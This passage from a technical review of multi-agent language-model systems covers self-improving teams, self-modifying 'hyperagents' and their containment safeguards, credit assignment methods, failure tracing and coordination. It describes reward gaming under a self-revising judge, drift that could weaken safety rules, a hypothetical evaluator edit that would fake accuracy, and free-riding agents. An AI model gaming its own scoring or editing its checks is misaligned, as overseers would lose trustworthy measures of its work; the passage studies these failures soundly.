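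Meta-Team's chairman makes the final decision on the team's rules. *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a team in which no agent has that role. Each agent contains a router, which decides where work should go, and an executor, which does the work. When a task arrives, the router can pass it on unchanged, split it or keep it. Both parts retrieve similar cases from the agent's memory, and when the memory is full, the agent discards the least useful entry.

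The team changes through numbers and stored examples instead of written rules. After agent $i$ passes a task to agent $j$, the strength of their connection becomes

$$w_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, w_{ij} + (1-\alpha)\, S,$$

where $S$ measures how successful the handover was and $\alpha$ sets how much the past counts. AgentNet removes a connection whose strength falls below a threshold. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8, the threshold is 0.3 and a connection starts at 0.5. Three complete failures in a row take it to 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256, and AgentNet cuts it. A similar formula updates a list of numbers that describes what each agent is good at, so an agent that succeeds at logic puzzles will get more of them.

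The design is not fully decentralised, because something has to compare all the agents' abilities to choose which one receives a task first. In the published procedure, a router that forwards a task likewise picks the best match from all the other agents. That choice doesn't use the connection strengths, so it is unclear how much cutting weak connections contributes.

With three agents running on GPT-4o-mini, learning raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.0% on mathematics and from 76% to 86% on a set of logic questions. Yang and colleagues also report a rise from 23% to 32% on tasks that require calling software tools, but their main results give 29% for what appears to be the same team. An example with five agents shows a drawback of having no overview. The question was which of two phrases had its adjectives in the correct order, and three agents in turn passed it on before a fourth answered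 it and a fifth confirmed the answer.

AgentNet averaged 52.7 on Hao and colleagues' benchmarks, below both their single agent and their unrevised team. The test put AgentNet at a disadvantage because it had about 20 practice tasks per set, compared with the 100 to 700 Yang and colleagues had used, and because Hao and colleagues switched off the learning AgentNet normally does while it works. The result doesn't rule out AgentNet doing better over a long period of use, but it gives little support for using AgentNet on a new kind of work with few examples.

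AgentNet also gives an operator less information about what the team has learned. The rule about looked-up figures states the lesson the team took from its mistake, whereas a drop in a connection's weight from 0.5 to 0.256 shows only that some handovers went badly.

### Changing the procedure that makes the changes

Both of these teams learn by a procedure that people wrote and the agents can't edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The language model's weights don't change.

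The method extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier system in which a coding agent repeatedly modified copies of itself. That system worked because its job was programming, so an agent that got better at its job also got better at editing its own code. Getting better at reviewing scientific papers, by contrast, doesn't make an agent better at programming. The earlier system also relied on a step written by a person to decide what to improve.

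A run starts with one simple hyperagent. It produces a modified copy of itself, and the software tests the copy and adds it to an archive if it works. The next parent can then come from anywhere in the archive. The chance of choosing version $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(v_i-\bar v)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $v_i$ is its score, $\bar v$ is the average of the three best scores and $n_i$ is the number of working copies it has already produced. A version that scores exactly $\bar v$ and has four copies gets a weight of $0.5/5 = 0.1$. One that scores 0.1 lower and has none gets 0.27, so it is almost three times as likely to be chosen. This keeps the search from concentrating on one early success. When the researchers removed the archive and had every version replace the last, the typical run made little progress.

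Zhang and colleagues used three kinds of task for the main experiments:

- **Programming.** The score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%.
- **Paper review.** The agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Accuracy rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing AI reviewer.
- **Robot training.** The agent wrote reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. After practising on walking, it had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A reward for height alone scored 0.348 and taught the robot to stand tall, while the hyperagents' rewards usually taught it to jump.

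After people rewrote its instructions for each task, the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 59% on paper review and 0.348 on robot training. The hyperagents scored higher, but not by a statistically significant margin, so their advantage is that they did not need people to rewrite their instructions.

To test whether the program had become better at improving, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper and robot runs and had them grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, a new task for them. They froze the meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. An untrained meta agent typically achieved no gain, while the experienced ones typically gained 63 percentage points. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 62 points, and transferring only the task agent gave 10. Most of the gain therefore came from what the program had learned about making changes. For instance,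 it had built a log of scores and a memory of which changes had worked.

The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. There are only four possible marks, so even random guesses in the right format would score well above zero. Much of the gain from 0 to 63 points may come from the experienced meta agents finding and fixing the format error. That is a real skill, but a smaller achievement than learning to grade mathematics. A grader designed by people scored 67% on the same test.

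The advantage also shrank with time. In a longer test that let the meta agent keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% after 200 rounds and those starting from scratch reached 61%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experience gave the program a faster start without clearly raising the level it could reach. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* presents the work as a possible route to self-accelerating AI. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish this, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

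As safeguards, the researchers ran the programs in sealed containers without general internet access and limited their time, memory and computing power. They also kept the final test tasks hidden and logged every prompt, code change and result, and people oversaw the runs. The hyperagents couldn't edit the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of rounds. In a side experiment, they could change how the software chose parents. Their methods did better than random choice but did not beat the formula that people had written, and neither difference was statistically significant.

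### When a team marks its own work

Meta-Team's agents comment on one another's work, but an outside evaluator decides whether the answer was right. Many real jobs, such as writing a market report or designing software, have no answer key for an evaluator to use. A team could have one of its own agents act as judge instead, but if that agent can revise its standards, those standards and the other agents' work can shift together with no outside check.

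Suppose an editor agent scores reports written by its teammates. It begins with a slight weakness for citations, and its score is the true quality $q$ plus a bonus $b$ for each of $c$ citations:

$$\text{score} = q + b\,c.$$

At first, a report has quality 6 and five citations, and the bonus per citation, $b$, is 0.1, so the editor gives it 6.5. The writers notice that reports with more citations score higher, so they add more, including some irrelevant ones. When the editor reviews the high-scoring reports to refine its idea of a good one, it sees that they all have many citations and doubles the bonus. Eventually a report has quality 5.5 and 15 citations, and the editor gives it 8.5. The score has risen by 2 points while the quality has fallen by 0.5.

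An operator could keep a copy of the original editor and have it score the new report. It would give 7.0, which would show that 1.5 points of the rise came from the change in the editor's standards. But the copy would still score the new report higher than the old one, because the writers have learned to exploit a weakness the editor had from the start. Comparing scores with the copy can therefore detect a change in standards, but not whether the work has improved. To judge that, the operator needs evidence from outside the team, for example from readers who check whether the citations support the claims.

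The same process could weaken rules about safe behaviour if the judge gradually stopped penalising breaches. Drift is harder to notice when the judge and the other agents use the same language model, since they are likely to overlook the same mistakes.

The experiments with Meta-Team and hyperagents don't measure this kind of drift, because neither let the agents change the evaluator. Scores from a fixed evaluator can still be misleading. On ResearchRubrics, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the reports against criteria written by people. The setup suggests that the team received these scores during revision, so part of its gain could come from learning what this model scores highly. The Ansible gain is more reliable evidence because software tests determined whether each repair worked. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method, hiding the final test tasks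 prevents a program from memorising them but not from exploiting flaws in the scoring it practises on.

One of their runs shows the value of a standard that the program can't change. The paper reviewer had started to accept 99% of submissions, and its accuracy was 49%, about chance. A check the hyperagent had written for lopsided predictions flagged the problem, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. Accuracy was measured against the conferences' actual decisions. If the hyperagent had also been able to edit the list of accepted papers, it could have raised the reviewer's accuracy to 99% by marking every paper as accepted.

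## Working out which decision earned the result

Even a reliable score for a finished task doesn't show which decisions earned it. Suppose a repair team makes 60 decisions and its change passes the tests. The orchestrator may have chosen the right locator, while the validator ran a check that had nothing to do with the bug. If training gives every decision the same reward of 1, it reinforces the irrelevant check as strongly as the good choice. Credit assignment means working out how much each agent, message or decision contributed to the result.

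### Why one score teaches so little

Over many runs, training can separate useful decisions from useless ones. For example, runs with an irrelevant check succeed no more often than runs without it. Zhang argues that this gets harder as traces lengthen, because each decision tends to account for a smaller part of the outcome while the outcome varies as much as before.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the cost can grow. Suppose the team succeeds about half the time, and a good choice raises its success rate by $d$ over a bad one. For that gap to be twice its standard error, training needs about

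$$n = \frac{2}{d^2}$$

runs with each choice. A gap of 20 percentage points takes 50 runs of each, but a gap of 2 points takes 5,000.

A single decision can matter a great deal even in a very long trace. In Zhang's example, a critic's warning that a plan will not work can turn a 1,500-step failure into a success. Dividing credit equally would give that warning no more than the routine messages around it. Zhang adds that academic methods mostly train on traces of 10 to 100 steps, so their results may make credit assignment look easier than it would be in a swarm that takes thousands of steps.

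It is also hard to learn whether creating a subagent was worthwhile. Suppose an orchestrator creates subagents only for hard bugs, where its teams succeed 50% of the time, and handles easy bugs alone, where it succeeds 80% of the time. It might have fixed only 30% of the hard bugs alone, but the traces contain no such attempts, so subagents appear to do harm. Zhang points out that we can't tell what a subagent was worth from runs in which the orchestrator never tried the alternative, without assumptions about what would have happened if it had.

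Comparing several attempts at the same task helps show which decision earned the result, except after a serial collapse, when none of the attempts delegates. The comparison is clearest for the first decision, because the attempts have already diverged by the time later ones are made.

Zhang offers both arguments as informal observations, not theorems. The survey proves neither, and it gives no rate at which the signal should weaken.

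### Dividing credit between two agents

Suppose agent A scores 0.4 alone, agent B scores 0.2 alone, and together they score 0.9. Splitting the credit equally would give each agent 0.45, even though A is stronger.

A difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001, is the team's result minus the result if one agent's action were replaced by a fixed default. If the default is to do nothing, each agent's credit is how much the team's score would fall without it. Without A, the team would score 0.2, so A gets $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. Without B, it would score 0.4, so B gets $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$. These credits add up to 1.2, more than the team's 0.9, because both agents get full credit for the 0.3 they gain only by working together.

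Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. They average what an agent adds over every order in which the team could assemble. A adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.7 if it joins second, so it gets 0.55. B adds 0.2 or 0.5 and gets 0.35. The shares add up to 0.9. For a set of agents $N$, where $v(S)$ is the score of a smaller team $S$, agent $m$ gets

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\big).$$

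The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in $S$ have joined before $m$, if all orders are equally likely.

| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B | Versions of the team to test, with $n$ agents | With 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from removing an agent | 0.7 | 0.5 | $n+1$ | 11 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | 0.35 | $2^n-1$ | 1,023 |

Each version of the team needs repeated runs because the same team can succeed once and fail the next time. With 100 subagents, the maximum for Kimi's swarm, removing each agent in turn would require 101 versions, and calculating exact Shapley values would require more than $10^{30}$. A developer can instead sample some of the orders in which agents could join, but this adds noise. Shapley values also assume a fixed list of agents. Zhang found no established equivalent for teams whose orchestrator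 decides the membership during the run.

Removing one agent at a time takes less computation than Shapley values, but it can also mislead when agents duplicate each other. If A and B each score 0.8 alone and 0.8 together, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so both get zero credit. Yet removing both would reduce the score to zero. Shapley values give them 0.4 each.

### Crediting agents by removing them

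*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method named after Shapley values. The paper calls it intractable to estimate every agent's credit in full, so SHARP uses the loss from removal as an approximation. For a run $\tau$ and a worker $m$, the credit is

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}),$$

where $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with that worker masked out. Since $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the credit is 1, 0 or −1. The planner, which splits up the task, earns a share of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. This part of its reward therefore treats a worker that spoiled the answer no worse than one that did nothing. SHARP adds these credits to a shared reward for the right answer and a reward for valid tool calls.

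On four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.56, while MATPO, a method that gives every agent the team's result, averaged 30.81. The paper's headline figure is a 14% relative improvement over multi-agent approaches, but the lead over MATPO, the strongest of them, is 1.75 points, or just under 6%. That lead ranged from 0.19 to 3.76 points across the four sets. MATPO also differs from SHARP in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the removal credits. The share of subagents that did harm fell by about a fifth, from 5.48% to 4.40%.

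Removing an agent also changes what the next agent reads. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can give the wrong credit. Suppose a locator's messages lead to a successful repair 75% of the time on average, but the message it sent this time has only a 60% chance of doing so. With no message, the team would succeed 20% of the time. Removal gives the poor message a credit of $0.60 - 0.20 = 0.40$, but compared with what the locator usually sends, the message's value is $0.60 - 0.75 = -0.15$.

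More runs don't correct this error, because removing the locator measures the value of having a locator, not the value of this message. The error is the same for every message the locator could have sent at that point, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it distorts comparisons between agents or between different points in the run.

### Comparing one message with another

The method that Chen, Sun and colleagues propose, C3, replaces a message with another that the same agent could have sent:

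1. It returns to the point in the trace just before the message.
2. It samples several messages from the agent, all written in the same context.
3. It runs the rest of the task several times from each message.
4. It credits each message with its average result, minus the average result of the other messages.

With $n$ messages and an equal number of runs from each, the credit for message $j$ is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j}\hat Q_k,$$

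where $\hat Q_j$ is the average result after message $j$. If three messages lead to success in 75%, 50% and 25% of runs, the best one gets $0.75 - 0.375 = 0.375$.

This is accurate on average only if the trace contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including memory, tool results and which agent acts next. A team that solves mathematics problems by exchanging text can meet this condition, but a repair team that has changed a live database can't, because restoring its messages doesn't restore the database.

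Chen, Sun and colleagues tested C3 on a pair of agents in which one writes a plan and the other solves the problem. With four runs from each plan, C3's ranking of the plans correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh runs. Two such reference rankings correlated with each other at only 0.73, so there was little room for improvement. The ranking from a critic, a model trained to predict each plan's value from the same data, correlated with the reference at 0.29.

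C3 worked much less well at the start of long chains. The researchers split its runs into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked an agent's opening messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The formula

$$\frac{S}{S+2N}$$

predicts these figures closely. Here $S$ measures how much the messages really differ in value, and $N$ is the noise in an average of four runs. From two agents to ten, $S$ fell from 0.077 to 0.003, while $N$ only rose from 0.023 to 0.049.

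That looks like the weakening signal that Zhang describes, but length doesn't fully explain it. When the same two agents took turns for four messages, the correlation was 0.46, well above the 0.16 for a chain of three agents. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its wording may matter little. By the formula, ranking its messages as reliably as in the two-agent chain would take about 230 runs from each message instead of four.

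The computation required also grows faster than the number of agents, because the rest of the chain has to run again for each alternative. With four alternatives at every point and four runs from each, a two-agent chain writes 24 extra messages and a ten-agent chain writes 760.

For training, Chen, Sun and colleagues generated two plans per problem and four solutions to each plan, which takes 10 messages instead of the 16 needed for eight separate runs. The pair trained with C3 solved 82.8% of MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 74.5% for the better of two other training methods. However, these agents could write at most 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the pair solved 88.5% before any training and 89.5% after training with C3, while the best result from the other methods was 89.0%. Much of the gain under the 512-token limit may therefore come from learning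 to fit a solution into a short message. The evidence that C3 makes training more efficient is stronger, since it used 37% fewer training tokens than the method that trains a critic.

### Changing one line of the plan

The same problem arises when an orchestrator writes a complete plan before the work begins. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) train such an orchestrator in *COLLATOR*. Its plan lists each agent's role, the capacity of the model it runs on and the other agents whose results it will receive. A score for the whole plan can't show whether the team failed because it used a weak model or because an agent lacked a result it needed.

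COLLATOR changes one field, runs the altered plan and compares the rewards:

$$\Delta R = R(\text{original plan}) - R(\text{altered plan}).$$

The change removes one dependency, replaces a specific role with a generic one, or moves an agent to the next weaker model. If the original plan scores 1.2 and the version without one dependency scores 1.3, then $\Delta R = 1.2 - 1.3 = -0.1$, and training makes the orchestrator less likely to write that dependency. This adjustment applies only to the words in the edited field. The orchestrator also learns from the reward for the whole plan, which combines task success with a bonus for using few tokens and a penalty for complicated teams.

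Across six benchmarks, COLLATOR averaged 90.72%, compared with 88.53% for the best alternative, a fixed tree of agents. On the three benchmarks where Chen, Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons from training, they had contributed the following:

| Benchmark | Accuracy gained from comparisons | Fewer tokens used by workers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 1.24 points | 15.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.92 points | 10.2% |
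| AQuA, algebra | 0.79 points | 31.7% |

The token savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains, the smallest of which amounts to two questions out of 254. The savings are also consistent with COLLATOR's edits, all of which make the plan simpler or cheaper. The comparisons therefore never test whether an extra dependency or a stronger model would have helped. No edit removes an agent, so they also don't show whether each agent was worth creating.

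### Giving each agent its own baseline

*Dr. MAS* (2026) takes an approach that needs no extra runs. Comparing every agent's reward with the same average can be unfair to agents with different jobs. If a solver takes part in every task and a verifier only in hard ones, their average rewards might be 0.6 and 0.2. Measured against a shared average of 0.5, the verifier's usual work looks bad on average.

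Dr. MAS therefore uses each agent's own mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

$$\hat A_k = \frac{R - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

If the verifier's standard deviation is 0.4, a success gives it $(1-0.2)/0.4 = 2$ and a failure gives it −0.5. If it succeeds in 20% of its tasks, these values average to zero. In the published training curves, using either the agent's own mean or its own standard deviation made progress smoother than using the team's figures. Using both gave the steadiest training and the best final result.

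When all the agents shared one model, Dr. MAS scored 54.8 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, and a competing method, Stronger-MAS, scored 50.0. Dr. MAS also led on two other sets of problems. When the agents had separate models, Stronger-MAS did better on the 2024 contest, but Dr. MAS still led on the other two sets.

A separate baseline corrects for differences between jobs but doesn't show which agents contributed to a particular success. If the solver found the answer and the verifier only repeated it, both still get positive credit. A developer could add message comparisons to fix this, but Zhang warns that combining methods can count a contribution twice. For example, a pivotal message could get credit once for its content and again through the orchestrator's decision to request it. Zhang found no published method that divides the team's reward exactly between such signals.

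### Agents that let the others do the work

A shared reward can also teach an agent to contribute almost nothing, which researchers call free-riding. Suppose a solver answers 80% of questions correctly, and a verifier could raise this to 82% by checking carefully. The verifier's reward averages 0.82 if it checks and 0.80 if it approves everything. Training would need thousands of runs to detect that difference. If the reward also penalizes tokens, and careful checking adds a penalty of more than 0.02, approving everything becomes the better policy.

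In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by removing one agent at a time from a pair in which one thinks and the other solves. Assigning credit explicitly often improved the pair's results, especially on MATH500, but the gains varied between models and datasets. A second method asks the agents to assess themselves and each other, but keeps the task's outcome as the dominant part of the reward. This matters because an agent that benefits from a good assessment has a reason to give itself one.

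In traces, a free-rider's messages may be brief approvals or restatements of what others have written. A stronger sign of free-riding is that the next agent does the same thing whichever message it gets. Chen, Sun and colleagues measure this as the mutual information between the choice of message and the next agent's response. A value near zero means the next agent ignores the message.

Even then, the agent may not be free-riding. Its teammate may have failed to use good advice, or two agents may have done the same useful work independently. A validator that catches one serious fault in 50 repairs will appear to contribute nothing to the other 49. A developer should therefore test the team without the agent on many tasks, including some with faults that the agent should catch.

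### Tracing a failure afterwards

The operator of a deployed team often wants to know why a particular task failed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark for this problem. It contains 380 traces from three systems, including 220 failures, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The mistakes come from real runs, though 44 of the failures come from SWE-Agent, which is a single agent with tools rather than a team.

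For every action, TraceElephant records what the agent read, what it wrote and which tools it used. According to *ReCast* (2026), failed traces from the two multi-agent systems have an average of 25.1 steps that could contain the decisive mistake, and a maximum of 59. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites gains of up to 76.5% from using full traces, which include inputs as well as outputs. Without the inputs, an operator can see that an agent gave a wrong answer but not whether it had received wrong information.

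Hao and colleagues used the 220 failures to compare three ways of reading a trace, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6. One analyser read the whole trace, separate analysers each read one agent's part, or separate analysers did the same and then exchanged findings. On traces of up to 128,000 tokens, the single analyser did better than the separate ones that didn't exchange findings. On longer traces, its accuracy fell sharply, and it did worse than they did at identifying both the agent and the step. Every trace fitted within the model's one-million-token limit, so the single analyser had all the evidence but used it less well on the longer traces.

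The analysers that exchanged findings did best at both lengths, so they would be a good choice for an operator who can run only one kind of analysis. Hao and colleagues divided the data at 128,000 tokens, but the single analyser could start to fall behind at a different length, particularly with a different model.

The correct label may also be a matter of judgement. For the slowest-read book, one expert could reasonably blame the searching agent and another the planner. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by collecting several experts' views of each failure, along with their reasons.

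Changing the suspected cause and rerunning the task can help settle such disagreements, and *TelemetrySuffBench* describes a method called REFLECT that does this. In the book example, an operator could add the missing warning to the searching agent's message and see whether the planner then names the right book. In a separate run, the operator could leave the message unchanged and tell the planner to check its sources. If both changes work, either agent could have prevented the mistake, and the operator can choose the fix that is more likely to help on other tasks.

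## Keeping training stable while every agent is learning

An operator can learn from changing one message and rerunning a task because the rest of the team stays the same. During training, every agent keeps adjusting to the others, so a style of report that suited the editor early on may be useless to it a thousand updates later.

### Why old experience misleads

From one agent's point of view, its teammates are part of the environment. Suppose agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ in situation $s$, while the others choose their actions $a_{-i}$ by their policies $\pi_{-i}$. The reward that agent $i$ can expect, and the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, are

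$$r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; r(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The functions $r$ and $P$ on the right belong to the task and stay fixed. The policies $\pi_{-i}$ change whenever a teammate learns, which changes $r_i$ and $P_i$ and makes the problem non-stationary for agent $i$. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected return can shift even when its own policy and the task stay the same.

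Suppose a locator can write short or long reports. While the editor still rereads the files, short reports lead to a fix 75% of the time and long ones 60%. Then the editor learns to rely on the reports, and the rates become 50% for short reports and 80% for long ones. If 90% of the locator's stored runs date from before the change, the average fix rates in the store are 72.5% for short reports and 62% for long ones. Training will keep favouring short reports until new runs make up more than a third of the store.

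Teammates react to what the agent does, so collecting more data doesn't solve this as it would if they varied at random around a fixed average. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the other learns to play scissors, which teaches the first to play rock, and so on. The usual proofs that reinforcement learning converges no longer apply, because they assume a fixed environment. In practice, agents that ignore the problem and learn independently can still do acceptably well, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review of the theory. It therefore makes sense to look for signs of instability before adding a remedy.

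With meta-learning, each agent must adapt to changes in how its teammates learn as well as changes in their policies. Within a task, the agents update their policies after each attempt. Kim and colleagues describe these updates as a Markov chain of joint policies, in which the team's current policies determine how likely each possible next set is. An agent can learn to anticipate these updates if its teammates always learn in the same way. For example, a validator may discover that the editor needs about three bugs to get used to terse reports, and write fuller ones until then. But the editor's outer loop also changes how the editor learns. After more meta-training, the editor may need only one bug, and the validator's extra detail on the next two is wasted.

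A developer can check whether the partners' way of learning has changed by testing the agent with saved copies of its earlier partners. It probably has changed if the agent's score after adaptation has dropped with the current partners but not with the saved ones.

### Teams that succeed only with themselves

Training can also converge and still produce agents that coordinate poorly with partners they didn't train with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate this with a game of ten levers in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two players each pick a lever without talking, and they score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. Players from separately trained pairs will usually pick different levers, so they score 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. If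 every pair had settled on the tenth lever, any two players would score 0.9 together.

Each pair's choice of lever is a convention, and nothing in the pair's own learning curve reveals that it is arbitrary. Cross-play does reveal it, by pairing agents from different training runs. If $J(A_1,B_2)$ is the score when team A supplies the first player and team B the second, the cross-play score of the two teams is

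$$XP(A,B) = \tfrac12\big(J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)\big).$$

Self-play tests a team with its own members. A much higher score in self-play than with outside partners suggests that the agents rely on habits those partners do not share.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues measured this gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random start.

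| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The standard agents played almost perfectly with themselves but hardly scored with agents from other training runs. One agent used a hint about a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play prevents such codes by shuffling the colours separately for each agent during training, so no colour can acquire a private meaning. In the extra task, agents predict whether a card is playable, which encourages them to act on what they know about the cards.

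Cross-play between runs of one method is an incomplete test. Twenty members of a board-game club each played with an Other-Play agent and a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent but only 9.15 with the self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random start. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) therefore adds a test with partners from methods that were never designed for cooperation with strangers.

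Two companies would never program a training method in quite the same way, so a more recent experiment tested whether differences in programming matter too. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained agents with 22 versions of Other-Play on Yokai, a newer cooperative game, and discarded the 11 versions that did poorly in self-play. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring for developers who can test only one version, although the experiment covered only one game and one method.

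Other-Play works only if the developer knows in advance which labels are interchangeable, such as the colours in Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement by giving agents a larger bonus than usual for keeping their choices random during training. The bonus discourages an agent from committing to an arbitrary choice early. After training, each agent takes its most likely action. In Hanabi, this brought cross-play scores close to self-play scores and beat the specialised methods. In Yokai, however, a bonus large enough to make every training run agree also made the agents play extremely badly.

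Some tasks leave little room for private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. A gap in cross-play can also have causes other than conventions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most of the gap in a cooking game to situations the agents had never encountered in training. When training games began from more varied situations, the gap in one kitchen almost closed.

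### Remedies and their prices

Each of these problems calls for a different remedy, and the signs in learning curves and traces help a developer choose.

| Sign | Remedy | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's reward predictions get worse whenever its teammates update | Share information during training | Needs everyone's data and usually a fixed team |
| The team's score rises and falls as agents react to each other | Freeze some agents | Frozen agents stop improving |
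| Agents change course together and overshoot | Update at different speeds or in turn | Slower training |
| Self-play is high but cross-play is low | Train with varied partners | Many extra agents to train |
| Agents keep taking the same job | Assign roles | A less flexible division of work |

**Sharing information during training.** During training, a critic, the network that predicts rewards, can see every agent's observations and actions. This lets it learn $r(s,a_i,a_{-i})$, which stays fixed when teammates' policies change, instead of $r_i(s,a_i)$, which changes with them. The agents don't need the critic after training, so they can still act on local information. Sharing information with the critic solves only part of the problem, because later rewards still depend on what teammates will do next. It also doesn't make a team's conventions easier for new teammates to understand. For example,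 a critic could perfectly predict the scores of a standard Hanabi team whose hints would still be unclear to an agent that hadn't trained with it.

A developer can keep training stable by freezing some of the agents. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) explains that if the other agents do not learn, their behaviour has fixed probabilities and ordinary single-agent methods are enough. Moonshot froze its orchestrator's subagents, and Zhang finds that this is the most common way to train an orchestrator and needs the fewest resources. Training all the agents together lets them all improve but needs stabilising, for instance with the separate baselines of Dr. MAS. In a third arrangement, each role learns from its own store of experience, which takes the most engineering. A developer can also alternate, freezing the editor while the validator learns and then freezing the validator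 while the editor learns.

**Updating at different speeds.** If both agents in the two-job game start on job 1, each sees that job 2 is free, and both may switch and collide again. Letting one agent update at a time prevents this. Hu, Hady and colleagues describe methods that update agents in sequence, with each update accounting for the changes teammates have just made. With ten agents, a round then takes ten consecutive updates. A developer can instead give some agents a much lower learning rate, so that the fast learners face partners who barely change, but the slow learners will then take longer to correct their mistakes.

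**Training with varied partners.** An agent that has practised with many kinds of partner may recognise a stranger's habits and respond to them. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes TALENTS, a method that records games between many agents, groups their strategies into $K$ types and trains a new agent to work with each type. During a game with a stranger, the agent keeps a weight for each type and raises the weights of those that predict the stranger's actions well. It then mixes in a small equal share:

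$$w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $\tilde w_c$ is the weight of type $c$ after the latest action.

This matters when a partner changes strategy. Suppose there are two types, and after many observations the agent's odds are a million to one for type A. The partner then switches to type B, and each new action is three times as likely under B. Without mixing, the agent must see 13 actions before it favours B. With $\alpha = 0.1$, no weight can fall below 0.05, and three actions are enough. When the partner was replaced halfway through a cooking game, the version without mixing failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

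The results were uneven. The researchers trained TALENTS and an ordinary agent with the same population of 24 partners, then tested both with 12 new ones. TALENTS scored 842 in an open kitchen, while the ordinary agent scored 470. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their scores were nearly equal, at 648 and 640. In a kitchen with strictly separate duties, TALENTS scored 57 and the ordinary agent 79. The researchers think that practice with many unhelpful partners gave TALENTS too little reward to learn the task there. The test partners were also similar to the training partners, and the researchers acknowledge that the method works only with new partners who resemble those in training. TALENTS took about 24 hours to train, on top of the time for the population and four to six hours for the network that models it.

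Training with varied partners doesn't help if they all miss the same strategy. In the lever game, partners trained by self-play never pick the 0.9 lever, so an agent that practises with them never earns anything by picking it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues also found that training with a population in Hanabi did not produce good cross-play.

**Assigning roles.** In the two-job game, giving job 1 to the agent listed first breaks the tie without any training. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, prevented this in a game where two agents had to reach two different goals. They shuffled the order in which one agent saw the goals, so "the first goal" could be a different goal for each agent. The agents learned to send each other a one-bit message and succeeded 89.4% of the time, but they still succeeded 88.6% of the time when every message was replaced with the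 same bit. They could probably avoid most collisions by watching each other.

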